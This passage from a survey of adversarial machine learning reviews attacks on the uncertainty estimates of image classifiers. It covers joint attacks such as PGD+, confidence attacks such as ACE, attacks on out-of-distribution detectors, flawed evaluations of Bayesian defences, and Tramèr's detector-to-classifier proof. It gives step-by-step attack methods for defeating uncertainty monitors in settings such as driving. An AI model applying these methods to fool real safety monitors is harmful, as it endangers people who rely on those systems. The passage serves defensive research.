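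*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tests a version of the reverse entropy detector, which flags images with suspiciously low entropy. According to the paper, this does not provide robustness, because it relies on knowing that the attack produced overconfidence. An attacker who knew about the detector could stop at an ordinary level of entropy. In the same paper, measures of epistemic uncertainty detected attacks less well than measures of total uncertainty, the opposite of what Smith and Gal had found.

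Smith and Gal wrote that dropout networks were harder to attack than ordinary ones, though they did not present dropout as a convincing defence. But in their own table, the two iterative attacks succeeded more often with dropout running, changing the label for 90 to 92% of images, compared with 74 to 76% without it. Dropout also lowered this network's accuracy on unaltered images, which may explain part of the gap.

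### Holes in the uncertainty

Smith and Gal also found a defect in dropout itself. They compressed MNIST into a two-dimensional map, turned points on the map back into images, and measured the mutual information at each point. The map looked sensible near the training data, but further away it had holes where the network was confident about nonsense images, including a scribble it classified as a 2.

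Their explanation is that the posterior has many separate peaks, each a different way of fitting the data. Dropout explores only the area around one peak, so it misses the disagreement between peaks. They suggested pooling several dropout networks trained from different starting points, and even a small pool made the holes visibly smaller. Such a pool may still miss some important peaks.

Gal and Smith used the holes for an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker lays a grid over the map, measures the network's uncertainty at each point, and keeps the confident points that are furthest from any training image. The resulting images look like nothing in particular, so the attack can make a network detect an object where there is none, but it does not disguise a real object. It also relies on a two-dimensional map, which works for digits but would be much too coarse for street scenes.

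### An attack with uncertainty as a constraint

Kathrin Grosse and her co-authors changed their minds about uncertainty within about a year. In *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues tested a simple monitor that rejected any input whose uncertainty or average score fell outside the range covering 95% of ordinary inputs. It caught most attacks on a spam filter, but not Carlini and Wagner's type. Results were mixed for attacks on classifiers that tell handwritten 1s from 9s, and poor for those that tell 3s from 8s or detect malware. They left testing against attackers who adapt to the monitor for later work.

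Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, then took the attacker's side. They looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that satisfies two constraints:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad U(x+\delta) \le U(x)$$

Here the confidence is in the wrong class. The second constraint is stricter than a fixed alarm threshold because the altered input's estimated uncertainty must be no higher than the original's. The altered input therefore passes any uncertainty threshold that the original passes.

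This problem is hard to solve directly on a Bayesian neural network because the network's uncertainty changes abruptly from one input to the next, so Grosse and colleagues solved it on a substitute, a Gaussian process classifier. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over smooth functions, and its prediction and uncertainty both vary gently with the input. It is also closely related to Bayesian networks, since a very wide one with a single hidden layer behaves like a Gaussian process. Gaussian processes need a lot of computation on large datasets, so the experiments used five two-class tasks (spam, two pairs of digits and two pairs of shoes or clothes) and tuned the substitute on only 750 examples.

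On the substitute, the attack always succeeded, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. Keeping the uncertainty down required almost no additional change. For 1 against 9, the average change was 0.053 with or without this second constraint, and for 3 against 8, adding it raised the average from 0.029 to 0.030.

Grosse and colleagues then used the same images, computed on the Gaussian process, in a transfer attack on Bayesian neural networks. For comparison, they also tested images from Carlini and Wagner's original attack, computed on an ordinary network. When the Bayesian networks got those comparison images wrong, their uncertainty was usually high, as expected from the Bayesian argument. But many of their errors on the Gaussian process images came with high confidence and low uncertainty.

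The evidence is more suggestive than conclusive. Grosse and colleagues published histograms of the uncertainty but set no alarm threshold and did not count how many wrong answers would have gone undetected. Two-class tasks on small grey images are also about the easiest setting for an attacker.

### Faulty tests of Bayesian detection

The belief that Bayesian networks resist attacks persisted after this work and even strengthened. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) supported it with a theoretical result that, with unlimited data and very large networks, the gradients an attacker would follow cancel out when averaged over the posterior. Experiments on small networks seemed to support this.

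Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind these claims and found mistakes that had weakened the attacks or made the detectors look better than they were. In every study they examined, the code applied the softmax function twice. A Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so it has already applied softmax to its output, but standard attack software takes raw scores and applies softmax itself. With ten classes, if the network is certain of one class, the second softmax lowers that class's probability from 1 to 0.23 and raises each of the others from 0 to 0.085. The loss that the attacker is trying to raise then cannot exceed 2.46, however wrong the network becomes, whereas the correct loss has no upper limit.

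Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs test had two further problems. Their network used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. It uses the mean and spread of the current batch of images during training, and should switch to fixed values in normal use. The code left batch normalisation in training mode and ran clean, attacked and noisy images as separate groups. A detector could therefore pick up on which group an image came from, but images from a camera would not arrive sorted this way.

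The other error was in how the code handled the noisy images, which counted as harmless. Their pixel values ran up to 255, but the code cut them off at 1. This destroyed most of the picture and left the noisy images looking much alike, so the network was very sure about them. Accepting these damaged images raised the detector's score. Once Feng and colleagues had corrected the errors, the detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

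A stronger attack on the same network first fooled the version with dropout switched off, then lowered the network's uncertainty with dropout switched on. Accuracy dropped to 2%, and the detector failed.

The corrections mattered even more for the claim that Bayesian networks still label attacked images correctly. The table compares published and corrected accuracy on MNIST digits attacked with 40-step PGD.

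| Approximation | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Besides applying softmax twice, these experiments had averaged the gradients of separate networks instead of attacking the average prediction. The networks also produced raw scores so large that the computer rounded the probabilities to exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient to zero. With a zero gradient, the attack never changed the input. Dividing the scores by 100 while computing the attack was enough to fix this. Feng and colleagues argue that the theory about unlimited data does not explain what happened in the experiments, though they don't dispute the theory itself.

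They suggest repeatedly raising the perturbation budget to see whether the model fails, a check that would have exposed much of this. If the budget allows a digit to change beyond recognition and the network still gets it right, the attack is probably flawed.

### Error first, low uncertainty second

For their own tests Feng and colleagues designed a joint attack called PGD+. It has two stages:

1. Forty steps of PGD push the average prediction away from its original label.
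2. Another forty steps start from the resulting image and lower the entropy, while the image stays within the budget around the original.

Each step uses ten networks sampled from the posterior. The attacker doesn't need true labels, because the attack uses the network's own first prediction instead. In the trials, this attack beat both 80 steps aimed at accuracy alone and an attack on a weighted sum of the two aims.

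A two-class calculation suggests why the order matters. Suppose the wrong class has a probability of 0.05. Raising its raw score increases the classification loss at a rate of 0.05 and the entropy at a rate of 0.14. Maximising the loss minus $\lambda$ times the entropy therefore pushes the prediction back towards the correct label whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.36. Once the wrong class is the more probable one, the conflict disappears, because raising its score further also lowers the entropy. A weighted sum uses the same $\lambda$ in both phases, and a value that suits the second may be too large for the first. Bryniarski and colleagues had avoided this difficulty by working on one condition at a time.

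Feng and colleagues measure the outcome by average selective accuracy. They mix equal numbers of clean and attacked images, reject the most uncertain ones, and compute accuracy on the rest. They average this accuracy over every rejection rate from 0% to 99%. If the network gets all clean images right and all attacked images wrong, accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect monitor rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images are gone. The worst monitor rejects the clean images first, so accuracy falls to zero. Feng and colleagues give scores of 87.5 for a perfect monitor, 50 for a random one and 12.5 for the worst.

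The two outer figures assume that accuracy changes in a straight line, which isn't quite right. When a perfect monitor has rejected a quarter of the images, 50 of the remaining 75 in every 100 are correct, so accuracy is 67% rather than the 75% a straight line would give. The exact limits are about 84.7 and 15.3, so a low score is slightly worse than it looks.

The table gives the scores for PGD on accuracy alone, followed by those for PGD+. FashionMNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing.

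| Approximation | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63, 60 | 48, 41 | not run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 25, 27 | 32, 29 | 23, 20 |
| Variational inference on parameters | 35, 20 | 31, 25 | 20, 20 |
| Variational inference on functions | 39, 18 | 31, 24 | 21, 20 |

On CIFAR-10, the only colour photographs in the set, all three methods scored about 20. The monitor was rejecting clean images and letting attacked ones through. Variational inference on functions, the most advanced of the practical methods, gives better uncertainty estimates on ordinary data, but here it matched dropout on CIFAR-10 and did worse than dropout on MNIST.

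Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the exception, with a score of 60 on MNIST. Its labels were no safer than those of the other methods, since accuracy under attack fell from 99.3% to 0.6%, but its uncertainty still carried some information about which answers were wrong. That fits the theory that a more faithful posterior leaves fewer holes. But 60 is much closer to chance than to perfect, and the score of 41 on FashionMNIST was below chance. The networks had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues leave open what would happen with larger ones. They also did not try to push the attack to its limit, so the true figure for MNIST may be lower.

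The attack budgets were standard, and the MNIST budget of 0.3 is large. At smaller budgets, Feng and colleagues found no clear advantage in accuracy for Bayesian networks over ordinary ones. They did not test how well the monitor works against weaker attacks and left that question for later work.

They also attacked images that belonged to none of the known classes, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network. Such an image has no correct label, so the attack only has to lower the network's uncertainty. The scores on CIFAR-10 fell to about 15.3, the lowest possible value. A robot fooled this way would mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one.

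Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) obtained a similar result in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, using pictures of letters and a small network trained on digits. Lowering the network's predictive entropy on letters took larger changes than raising it on digits, so hiding uncertainty may be harder than creating it. They regard PGD+ as a heuristic and offer a more general method. PGD+ has become one of the standard tests, used for example in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025).

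### Accuracy attacks that also silence the alarm

In most rows of the table, the second stage of PGD+ made less difference than one might expect. On CIFAR-10, the first stage's forty steps, which targeted only accuracy, had already made the monitor tend to rate attacked images as less uncertain than clean ones.

This happens because PGD raises the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, which keeps growing as that probability approaches zero. Even after the label changes, the attack keeps moving probability to the wrong classes, usually to one of them. The entropy then falls, which also limits the mutual information, since it can't exceed the entropy. Smith and Gal had pointed out this side effect in 2018, and the very low entropy scores in their cats-and-dogs table are consistent with it.

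Attacks that stop early are easier to detect. Against the one-step attack, dropout on MNIST scored 83, close to perfect, even though the attack had cut accuracy to 10%. With the same network and budget, forty steps brought the score down to 25. This largely explains why Rawat and colleagues, who took one step, saw uncertainty rise on every network they tried.

*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) still takes the older view, concluding that its network signals unreliable predictions under attack. The study trained the network on simulated pictures of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, and ran it 100 times per image with dropout switched on. Its main evidence about attacks is a single picture of a grenade, for which uncertainty rose to at most 0.555 under the one-step attack, but to 2.454 and then 5.614 under PGD as the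 attack budget grew. None of the attacks was designed to keep the uncertainty low, and the study cites neither Carlini and Wagner's evasion nor the work of Feng and colleagues.

The PGD figures probably do not contradict the fall in uncertainty, because the variance of 5.614 must come from raw scores. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, and the sum over four classes cannot exceed 0.75. If the wrong class leads by 18, 20 and 22 in three passes, the variance of its lead is 2.7, yet every pass gives it a probability above 0.9999999. A monitor based on probabilities would show almost no uncertainty. The dropout layer sits just before the final layer, so any attack that inflates the signals entering it will also tend to inflate the variance of the raw scores.

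A raw-score monitor might still catch careless attackers, but the study sets no threshold and reports no false alarm rate. One of its examples suggests that a threshold would be hard to set. A noisy picture that the network classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839, higher than for any of the one-step attacks. The study acknowledges that the method may not work against every type of attack and calls for tests on real data. In mine clearance, the dangerous error is a landmine that the network labels as harmless with low uncertainty, and an attacker who knew about the monitor would try to cause that error.

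## 2021 to 2023: attacks aimed at the uncertainty estimate itself

Some attackers can do damage by changing only the uncertainty estimate and leaving the label alone, because every perception network already makes mistakes. If an attacker lowers the uncertainty on those mistakes, the monitor accepts them, even though the network makes no more errors than before. Raising the uncertainty on correct predictions makes the machine slow down or hand over control unnecessarily.

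Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, explain the motive with a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident about. If an attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender changes the model's labels, the lender may notice the drop in accuracy. Changing only the confidence leaves accuracy unchanged. The change to the input can also be smaller, because the input doesn't have to cross the boundary between two classes. Even a partly successful attack does some harm, because it only has to rank one wrong answer above one right answer in confidence. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) adds that a user who sees the usual labels would not notice the attack.

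### Swapping the confidence of right and wrong answers

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method ACE, for attack on confidence estimation. Let $\hat y$ be the label that the network gives to image $x$, $y$ the true label and $\kappa(x, \hat y)$ the network's confidence in its own label. The attack replaces the image with

$$\tilde x = \begin{cases} x - \epsilon \, \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \kappa(x, \hat y)\right) & \text{if } \hat y = y \\ x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \kappa(x, \hat y)\right) & \text{if } \hat y \ne y \end{cases}$$

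In practice the attacker goes through these steps:

1. Get the network's label for the image and compare it with the true label.
2. Compute one gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the confidence in the network's label.
3. If the label is right, move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel the other way.
4. Check the label again. If it has changed, halve $\epsilon$ and repeat step 3. After 15 failures, leave the image as it was.

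The check in step 4 keeps accuracy constant. Correctly labelled images end up close to the class boundary, where confidence is low, and wrongly labelled ones end up further from it.

The method's main weakness is that the attacker has to know the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using a second accurate model's predictions instead. They also point out that some attackers don't need the true labels. Someone attacking the lender could raise the confidence of every approval and lower that of every refusal. An attacker who wants a car to miss pedestrians could raise the confidence of every "no pedestrian" prediction.

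### How much the ranking suffers

Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage by sorting the images by the network's confidence and keeping only the most confident predictions. Coverage is the share of images kept, and risk is the share of kept predictions that are wrong. In their example, a small network on CIFAR-10 has a risk of about 5% at full coverage, but only 0.5% at 80% coverage. The risk-coverage error is the average risk over all levels of coverage. They multiply it by 1,000, so a published value of 63 means an average risk of 6.3%.

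The possible range depends on the network's overall error rate $e$. If the confidence carries no information, the average risk is simply $e$. If every wrong answer outranks every right one, the average risk reaches its maximum:

$$e + e \ln\frac{1}{e}$$

For an ensemble that gets 77.82% of images right, $e$ is 22.2% and the maximum is 55.6%. A perfect ranking would give 2.7%.

The table shows the average risk for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet when the attacker has full access to the model. The attack size is on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

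| Model | No attack | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 7.0% | 8.6% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 6.5% | 7.4% | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 6.4% | 7.1% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 6.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 51.1% |

At a perturbation size of 0.0005, the average risk of the ten-member ensemble roughly doubled to 13.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 77.82%. Ranking predictions by confidence was still much better than ranking them at random, which would give a risk of 22.2%. At 0.005, the confidence ranking was close to the worst possible. Larger ensembles held up better, as Galil and El-Yaniv note, but they lost most of that advantage at the largest perturbation size.

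A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale that image files normally use. A file with whole-number pixel values couldn't store it, so the attacker would have to change the numbers after the software has decoded the image. The result for 0.0005 is therefore better evidence of how sensitive the estimates are than of what someone could do to a camera. The largest change, 0.005, is a little over one step, which an ordinary image file can store and a person would hardly see. At this size, if a user had kept only the 20% of images on which another classifier, EfficientNet, was most confident, almost all of the answers would have been wrong.

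The network had already given all of those wrong answers before the attack. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network that mislabels more than a fifth of the images gives the attacker many errors to exploit. A road-sign classifier with an error rate of 3% gives far fewer, and the attacker can't choose when they occur. The method would matter most in fog or darkness, when a driving network makes more errors even without an attack and the alarm is most useful.

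### Attacks without access to the model

In the black-box version, the attacker can query the target network for labels but knows nothing else about it. The attacker computes the gradient on a substitute model, so this is a transfer attack. Galil and El-Yaniv tried two substitutes against the five-member ensemble: another ensemble of ResNet50 networks and an ensemble of three different architectures.

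| Attack size | Same architecture | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.005 | 27.9% | 18.2% |
| 0.05 | 38.1% | 29.1% |

The average risk was 6.4% without an attack, and a random ranking would give 22.4%. When the substitute's architecture matched the target's, a change of about one step in 255 was enough to make the confidence ranking worse than random. When the architectures differed, the attacker needed a larger change (0.05 is about 13 steps). Accuracy stayed at 77.61% throughout because the attacker could still check every label.

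The attack also worked on Monte Carlo dropout, and it was more effective when it targeted the softmax confidence with dropout switched off than when it targeted the dropout variance directly. With the variance across ten dropout passes as the uncertainty estimate, the average risk for a small network, MobileNetV2, was about 12% without an attack. Attacking the variance with a perturbation size of 0.005 raised it to 45.3%, while attacking the softmax confidence raised it to 62.4%. Targeting the softmax confidence was also more effective against SelectiveNet, an architecture that learns a separate output for rejecting inputs. Without an attack, one version misclassified 0.67% of the images it accepted. This rose to 7.72% when the attack targeted the rejection output and to 8.29% when it targeted the softmax confidence.

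Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that softmax confidence lets the attacker control the distance to the class boundary more directly. Carlini and Wagner had found something similar in 2017, when their attack on dropout worked only after they left the variance out of the loss. A defender therefore gains little by hiding which of these estimates the monitor uses.

### Raising uncertainty takes less effort

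*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) also left the labels unchanged, and its test images included German traffic signs. Its black-box attack tries random changes to an image and uses the network's output probabilities to keep those that move the confidence in the desired direction without changing the label. On a network that recognised 97.2% of the signs, the attack lowered the average confidence from 98.0% to 59.1%, with a median of 103 queries per image. When used to raise confidence, it brought the average to 99.8%, but there was little room left above 98%.

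For signs with a starting confidence of about 90%, the attack needed on average 12 queries to lower the confidence by ten percentage points and 99 queries to raise it by about as much. The softmax function explains at least part of this difference. With two classes, lowering the confidence from 90% to 80% requires shrinking the gap between the two raw scores by 0.8, while raising it from 90% to 99% requires widening the gap by 2.4.

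The same asymmetry did little to protect the digit network that Arce and colleagues attacked. They altered letters by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 to lower the network's entropy on them, which nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits.

For a robot, this means false alarms probably take less effort to cause. They are also easier to notice, because the robot keeps stopping, but they may tempt the operator to raise the alarm threshold.

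Detectors built to recognise attacked images were less dependable here. SpectralDefense, which analyses the frequencies in an image, had an area under the curve of 99.1% for ordinary black-box attacks on the traffic signs, but only 50.4%, about the level of chance, for the black-box attack that raises confidence. When Obadinma and colleagues raised confidence using gradients instead of a black-box search, the same detector scored 99.0%. The difficulty of detection therefore depended on the attacker's search method as well as the goal.

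### Three ways to lower uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues put these attacks into a common scheme. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty estimate and an underconfidence attack raises it, in both cases regardless of whether the prediction is right. In security terms, overconfidence damages the system's integrity, because people and software trust outputs they should reject. Underconfidence damages its availability, because they start to ignore outputs that are fine. The attacker solves

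$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \gamma \, U(x + \delta)$$

with $\gamma = 1$ for overconfidence and $\gamma = -1$ for underconfidence. Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence, and compared three objectives for methods that average several predictions:

| Attack | What the attacker minimises | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance | The variance between the predictions | None intended |
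| Auto-target | $-\log \bar p_c$, where $c$ is the most likely wrong class | Makes it wrong |
| Stabilising | $-\log \bar p_c$, where $c$ is the most likely class, right or wrong | Keeps it |

The auto-target attack is a joint attack adapted from the method Carlini and Wagner used against dropout. Unlike the auto-target attack, the stabilising attack does not require the predicted class to be wrong.

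All three attacks used PGD on CIFAR-10, with 150 steps and budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The stabilising attack lowered both variance and entropy more than the other two, even though one of them, the minimum-variance attack, is designed to minimise variance.

At 8/255, every attack reduced the variance of a five-member ensemble to the order of 0.000001. For networks trained with dropout, the variance fell only to around 0.0001. Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find ensembles the least robust method. Some of the gap probably arises because dropout draws new random patterns after the attacker has finished, whereas the five ensemble members stay the same. The difference may not matter for a monitor, since the threshold in Carlini and Wagner's test of dropout was 0.02, about 200 times the higher of the two figures.

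Galil and El-Yaniv's earlier finding that ensembles are more resilient than single networks seems to contradict this, but the two studies used different measures and attack sizes. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, while Ledda and colleagues measured how low the uncertainty goes. Galil and El-Yaniv saw the clearest advantage for ensembles at an attack size of 0.0005, and Ledda and colleagues used 8/255, which is about 60 times larger. Ledda and colleagues expect that using more than five ensemble members would help but require more computation.

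### Why uncertainty rises before it falls

The auto-target attack starts at a disadvantage because an image must pass through a region of high uncertainty on its way to the wrong class. The uncertainty rises even if the ensemble's members disagree no more than usual about the raw scores. Suppose an ensemble has two members and two classes, and the wrong class's raw score leads by $m-1$ in one member and $m+1$ in the other, for an average lead of $m$. The table shows the probability each member assigns to the wrong class and the variance summed over both classes.

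| Average lead of the wrong class | Probability of the wrong class | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0001 and 0.0009 | 0.0000003 |
| −5 | 0.002 and 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.982 and 0.998 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 0.9991 and 0.9999 | 0.0000003 |

The members' raw scores differ by two points in every row, but the softmax function turns that gap into very different probabilities only near the class boundary. An image that starts at −5 must move 13 points to become a wrong answer with a variance of 0.0000003. The stabilising attack reaches the same variance by moving the image three points in the other direction, and the image keeps its correct label.

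In the experiments, the auto-target attack left more uncertainty than the stabilising attack at small budgets, but mostly caught up as the budget grew. It still left more at 8/255 when Ledda and colleagues switched on dropout in a network trained without it.

The results also depended on which image the attack program saved. A standard program saves an image once the network mislabels it, so the reported uncertainty first rises with the budget and then falls. If the program always saves the image with the lowest uncertainty so far, the reported uncertainty falls steadily. But the network may still label that image correctly, which is a success only for an attacker who doesn't care about the prediction. Low average uncertainty therefore demonstrates a successful joint attack only if the network also mislabels the same images.

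### Whole scenes

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so its uncertainty estimate is a map with a value at each pixel. Even without an attack, uncertainty is high along the edges of objects, where the label changes from one pixel to the next. Ledda and colleagues attacked such a network on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and allowed changes of up to 2/255.

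Minimising the variance lowered the uncertainty overall but left much of it along the edges. They therefore tried to remove the edges by pushing every pixel towards the same class $c$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \log \bar p_{\omega, c}(x + \delta)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all pixels and $\bar p_{\omega,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ at pixel $\omega$. The easiest target is the class that already covers most of the image, usually the background. With this target, both variance and entropy fell across the map. Forcing a wrong label onto the image while also lowering uncertainty was harder than lowering uncertainty alone. The attack changed a large region but didn't lower the uncertainty as far.

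This evidence is preliminary because it consists of example images from one network, with no success rates or alarm threshold, and 2/255 is a small budget. The background attack may also be more dangerous than its description as a pure uncertainty attack suggests. "Background" is the wrong label wherever an object stood, so an attack that erases a pedestrian and leaves low uncertainty meets both conditions of a joint attack at those pixels. However, a map with only one class would look odd for a road, and a simple plausibility check on the whole scene might catch it.

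### Making the unfamiliar look familiar

Vehicles also encounter objects their networks have no label for, such as lost cargo. A segmentation network has a fixed list of classes and mostly treats such an obstacle as background, according to *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (2024). Developers therefore add a detector for out-of-distribution inputs. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, describes one that finds gaps in the area the network recognises as road and scores them as possible obstacles. If an attacker can make the unknown object look familiar, the car may lose its only warning of the obstacle.

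Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested this before the attacks on confidence described above. They changed images unlike anything in CIFAR-10 until a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned them to a chosen class, then checked whether two detectors flagged them. One detector, ODIN, adjusts the input and the softmax function so that confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. The other is a classifier trained to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes when an image is unfamiliar. Each detector's threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. The table shows the share of attacked images that each detector missed.

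| Source of the images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Trained classifier, 8/255 | Trained classifier, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

The trained classifier seems much safer, but the attack on it must have got stuck, because the miss rate didn't approach 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on how much the image could change. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image with a real CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector would normally accept. They suspect that the gradients were uninformative. ODIN's good result on random noise also depended on the network, since with a different one it missed nearly all of the attacked noise images.

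The idea was also tested on printed objects. A traffic-sign classifier with 98.5% accuracy misclassified custom-made signs that were not traffic signs as the traffic signs the attackers had chosen, with a reported success rate of 95.2%. The classifier's confidence was high, so a monitor based on softmax confidence would probably have accepted its answers.

In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) extended the attack to methods designed to estimate uncertainty. Their motivating example is a self-driving car in extreme weather, which ought to be uncertain about what it sees. The attack uses PGD to raise the probability of whatever class the network already finds most likely, which moves the image towards the nearest familiar class. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method rejected before and after the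 attack, at a confidence threshold of 0.9. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, and the perturbation budget was about 4/255.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP (a Gaussian process on top of a network) | 90% | 2% |
| DUE (a different Gaussian process method) | 95% | 81% |
| DUQ (distance to class centres) | 100% | 72% |
| Deep ensemble | 53% | 43% |

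The ensemble lost only ten percentage points, but this is weak evidence that it is robust. To make the comparison with specially trained ensembles fair, Zeng and colleagues attacked the ensembles with a single step, but they used ten steps against the other methods. Doubling and quadrupling the allowed change to each image made the ensemble reject more images, up to 76%. An attacker allowed larger changes can still make smaller ones, so the rise suggests that the single step overshot. The ensemble had also accepted almost half of the house numbers before the attack.

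The ranking of the other methods also varied with the dataset. DUE resisted fairly well here, but when the networks had learned digits and the unfamiliar images were letters, its rejection rate fell from 69% to 1%. DUQ still rejected 78% of the letters, but on house numbers its rejection rate fell to 4% at the largest budget. Zeng and colleagues counted rejections only among unfamiliar images, so a method could have scored well by rejecting almost everything, which would make it impractical for driving.

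Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 familiar images with 900 unfamiliar ones and attacked the unfamiliar ones. As the attack was allowed to make larger changes, the monitors began to reject the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. Distance-based uncertainty became unreliable after very small changes, but larger changes didn't defeat it completely. Ledda and colleagues suggest this was because the attack could not easily move unfamiliar images all the way to a class centre.

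### Better detectors, same weakness

Large modern networks separate familiar from unfamiliar images far more accurately, but small changes to the images can still fool them. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested a large vision transformer on the hard task of telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. The detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of each class, adjusted for how much those features normally vary. Its area under the curve was 97.98%, slightly above a human benchmark of about 96%. Changes of 1/255 to the unfamiliar images reduced it to 41.33%, worse than guessing.

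Softmax confidence did even worse, dropping from 94.28% to 27.48%. A relative version of the distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, fell only from 97.11% to 71.84%. Fort also found that averaging the scores of several detectors helped. These figures come from attacks on 128 images, using 30 small steps at a fixed setting, so they don't show how much further a stronger attack could lower the scores. *HALO* (2025), which presents a detector trained to resist attacks, warns that an attack whose loss is designed for softmax scores may make detectors based on the relative distance look more robust than they are.

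Detectors with built-in defences often looked strong because researchers had attacked the wrong part of the system. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that some researchers had attacked only the classifier, while others had allowed changes of only 1/255 or had left the familiar images alone. They used PGD at 8/255 to attack the detector's own score, so that it rated familiar images as unfamiliar and vice versa. Almost all of the defended detectors then did worse than chance. Attacking both groups of images is a severe test, but it is fair for a vehicle because an attacker could have a reason to cause either kind of error.

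Standard comparisons of these detectors still omit such attacks, according to *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024). Including an attacker who knows the detector can change the results completely. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies heavily altered images that a CIFAR-10 network still classifies as the attacker wants. A Mahalanobis detector with a 5% false alarm rate caught all of them. After the attacker added a small distance penalty to the loss, the detector caught none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A second detector, fitted to different data and unknown to the attacker, did no better, so the attacker only needed to know that some detector of this type was in use.

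*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a score that measures whether the network's decision stays the same when the input changes slightly. Against ordinary PGD at 8/255, softmax confidence had an area under the curve of 0.023, because the attack made the network very confident in the wrong class, while the consistency score reached 0.73. When the attack also had to evade the consistency score, it succeeded only 6% of the time at 4/255 and 9% at 8/255. But this was a single type of adaptive attack, with a fixed weight between its two aims. Bryniarski and colleagues had shown that attacks of this kind waste much of their budget. The paper does not claim robustness, since it did not test stronger attacks.

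## 2020 to 2026: training and proofs that try to protect the uncertainty estimate

Many detectors looked reliable until someone designed an attack for them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a reliable detector could turn it into a classifier that labels attacked images correctly. Nobody has yet built a very good classifier of that kind, which makes the detectors' failures less surprising. The proof also covers uncertainty monitors, since they either accept or reject each prediction.

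### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr counts a detector as robust on an image if it meets two conditions. It must accept the unaltered image with the right label. For every change within the budget $\epsilon$, it must either reject the result or still label it correctly. A joint attack on that image is then impossible. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything:

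1. Run the detector on the input $\hat x$. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search every image within half the budget, $\epsilon/2$, of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has turned the image $x$ into $\hat x$ with a change of at most $\epsilon/2$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but $x'$ can't be far from the original:

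$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

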